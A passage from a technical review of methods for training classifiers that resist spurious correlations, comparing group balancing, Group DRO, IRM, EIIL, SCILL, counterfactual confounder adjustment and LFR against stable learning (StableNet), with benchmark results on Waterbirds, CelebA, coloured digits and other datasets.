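| EIIL, SCILL | A reference model that relies on the spurious features | None |
| Counterfactual adjustment | The confounder's value for each sample | The confounder's value for each sample |
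| CNBB, StableNet | None | None |

#### Attribute labels

Group DRO and group balancing both start from a list of groups, such as waterbirds on land. Group balancing is the simpler method. It reweights or subsamples the groups to equal size, as Sagawa and colleagues did, before ordinary training. Idrissi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that this is enough.

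The four Waterbirds groups have 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56 images. Giving each group the same total weight reduces the effective sample size from 4,795 to about 650, and keeping 56 images from each group leaves 224. Balancing weights cause the same loss of data, so knowing the attribute doesn't avoid it, but the labels do make it certain which correlation to remove.

*Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) compares the two approaches on robust coverage, which summarises worst-group accuracy over a range of trade-offs with average accuracy. Brackets show standard deviations over three runs.

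| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3 (1.3) | 78.9 (1.7) |
| Class reweighting | 68.9 (1.1) | 77.2 (2.8) |
| Group reweighting | 78.8 (5.6) | 84.2 (0.5) |
| Group DRO | 80.8 (0.6) | 84.2 (0.6) |

Group reweighting matched Group DRO on CelebA and came close on Waterbirds, though its results there varied much more. Balancing only the classes, which needs no attribute labels, did slightly worse than ERM on both. Uneven weights help only if they target the right samples. Focal loss, which gives more weight to samples the network finds hard, also did worse than the unweighted baseline. In a milder version of Zhang and colleagues' unbalanced test, it scored 76.1% on PACS, against 78.1% for plain ResNet-18 and 82.4% for StableNet.

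Incomplete attribute labels can be worse than none. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), ERM, which uses no attribute labels, reached 60% accuracy on the minority groups of Waterbirds. Group DRO reached 83% with every label, but roughly 44% with only some of them. A version designed for missing labels reached about 65%, so it still missed most of the benefit of full labelling.

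#### Environments and inferred groups

IRM requires only a label for each sample's environment, so users don't have to identify the spurious feature. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) tested it on coloured digits like those in Lin and colleagues' example, but kept the two training environments separate. Its accuracy was 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test.

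*Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) argues that this dataset hides a weakness of IRM because its two training environments are very similar. When colour, label and environment are more strongly linked, a network can satisfy IRM's penalty using features that reveal which environment an image came from. IRM's accuracy fell steadily as the experimenters strengthened these links.

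When the training data has no environment labels, EIIL splits it into a majority group, where a reference model's prediction from spurious features is correct, and a minority group, where it is wrong. Chen and colleagues prove that two conditions are necessary for such groups to work.

They call the first condition falsity exposure, which requires every spurious feature that helps predict the label to change its relation to the label between groups. Suppose colour matches the label in 90% of images and a patch matches it in 80%, independently of colour once the label is known. A reference model that relies on these two features predicts from colour whenever they disagree, so the split separates images by whether colour matches the label. The patch still matches the label in 80% of the images in each group, so it looks stable and the invariance penalty does not reject it.

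The second condition is label balance, meaning the classes must occur in the same proportions in every group. If one group is mostly dogs and the other mostly cats, even a genuine dog feature will predict "dog" with different reliability in the two groups, so the penalty discourages its use. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the ratio of one class to the other was 2.87 in one of EIIL's two groups and 0.17 in the other.

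SCILL repairs both faults. It keeps splitting the data until the reference model's guess no longer predicts the label within any group, then weights each sample by

$$w_g(y) = \frac{P(Y=y)}{P(Y=y \mid g)},$$

where $g$ is the sample's group. The weights turn out to be essential. Without them, SCILL's accuracy on the two-feature digits fell from 62.5% to 51.0%, about the same as ERM's. On a test set of sentence pairs built to defeat shortcuts, SCILL with the IRM penalty scored 69.1%, against 65.4% for EIIL and 64.9% for ERM, all with settings chosen on training-like data.

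Sample weights succeed here, but SCILL's weights differ from stable learning's because they depend on the label and work together with an invariance penalty. Errors in the reference model also carry over to SCILL, since its guarantee requires a reference model that uses only spurious features. Chen and colleagues also assume that the stable and spurious features are independent given the label.

#### A measured confounder

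If the user has recorded the confounder itself, it's possible to subtract its effect from the network's features. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, trains an ordinary network and extracts the features before its last layer. For each feature $X_j$, he fits a linear regression on the label $Y$ and the confounder $C$,

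$$X_j = \mu_j + \beta_{jY}Y + \beta_{jC}C + \text{residual},$$

and replaces $X_j$ with $X_j - \hat\beta_{jC}C$ in both the training and the test data. A new logistic regression on the adjusted features makes the predictions. The method assumes that label and confounder affect the image in the same way in training and test, and it needs the confounder's value for every new image, though not its label.

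He tested this on digits whose colour matched the label in 98% of training images, and varied the match rate in test images from 98% down to 10%, with 100 repetitions. The adjusted classifier stayed accurate throughout, while the unadjusted one got worse as the shift grew. The adjustment reduced accuracy somewhat when there was no shift, because colour was then a useful clue.

Chaibub Neto's comparison with balancing is more relevant to stable learning. He also trained networks on data in which each combination of label and colour made up a quarter of the images. The digit determines the label in this data, so this is close to the balance that stable learning tries to achieve, and he balanced on the true colour instead of a learned feature. Balancing helped, but accuracy still fell considerably under the stronger shifts.

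He explains that balancing changes only the training data, so the test features still contain colour. A network could therefore still depend on colour, although one that had learned to ignore it would have nothing to subtract. The shortage of exceptions probably contributed, since each of the two rare combinations had only 600 original images, which he supplemented with 24 rotated copies of each image. Exact weights at 98% agreement would leave an effective share of about 8%, by the earlier formula.

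### The case for asking for nothing

Reweighting's biggest advantage over all these rivals is that it needs none of the extra information they use. A photo collection can have thousands of backgrounds that nobody has labelled, and a hospital may not know which of its habits have left traces in the records. Inferring environments from such data can reduce accuracy. DG-MMLD, which relies on inferred environments, scored 47.2% on NICO, where each class has its own contexts. That was 4.5 points below plain ResNet-18 and well behind StableNet. Zhang and colleagues suggest that there were too many contexts to cluster. The result comes from StableNet's own developers, but the method makes most sense for this kind of problem.

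Stable learning isn't the only approach that works without environment labels. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) tests spectral decoupling, which penalises large network outputs. Without environment labels, the method reached 67.2% accuracy on coloured digits, compared with 23.9% for ERM and 67.1% for IRM, which used the labels. But Lin and colleagues' argument implies that a method that relies on shape here without environment labels would wrongly rely on shape if colour were the reliable feature.

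*Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) introduces another rival method, LFR, which uses the loss of each image under an ordinary network to select a balanced set for retraining. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) on Waterbirds as the correlation between bird and background increases. Deep Feature Reweighting is the last-layer method that uses attribute labels.

| Method | 70% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
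|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.4 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 48.7 | 30.3 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 91.6 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 83.3 |
| LFR | 79.7 | 86.5 | 86.9 | 85.3 | 86.3 |

LFR did worse than ERM at the weakest correlation and far better at the strongest. Data with a 100% correlation contains no exceptions to learn from, so the results in the last column must depend on other images or on features from pretraining. A table like this for StableNet would be the most direct test of whether balancing still works under strong spurious correlations, but none seems to exist.

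A method may need labels for tuning even if it doesn't need them for training. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) points this out for several rivals, including EIIL, whose published results relied on a validation set with group labels. One version of the paper's own method is tuned on inferred groups instead, and it was the only method in the comparison that needed no group labels at any stage. By the same standard, if StableNet works only after careful tuning on images from the new environment, its user still needs information about that environment.

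The newest evidence on weights and tuning comes from industrial tabular data. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine synthetic samples with weights for whole clusters, because weights fitted to individual samples can pick up noise from a validation set that doesn't resemble the test data. The table gives accuracy on a gas-sensor dataset.

| Weights | Original data | With their synthetic data |
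|---|---|---|
| Equal | 64.8% | 68.0% |
| Importance weights | 66.0% | 62.4% |
| A scheme labelled "Approx." | 44.1% | 43.4% |
| Cluster weights | 66.2% | 69.1% |

The best weights raised the score by one to two points, less than the synthetic data did, and the worst lowered it by more than 20. This comparison doesn't include StableNet, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to test StableNet against Group DRO, invariant learning and ERM under the same tuning protocol.
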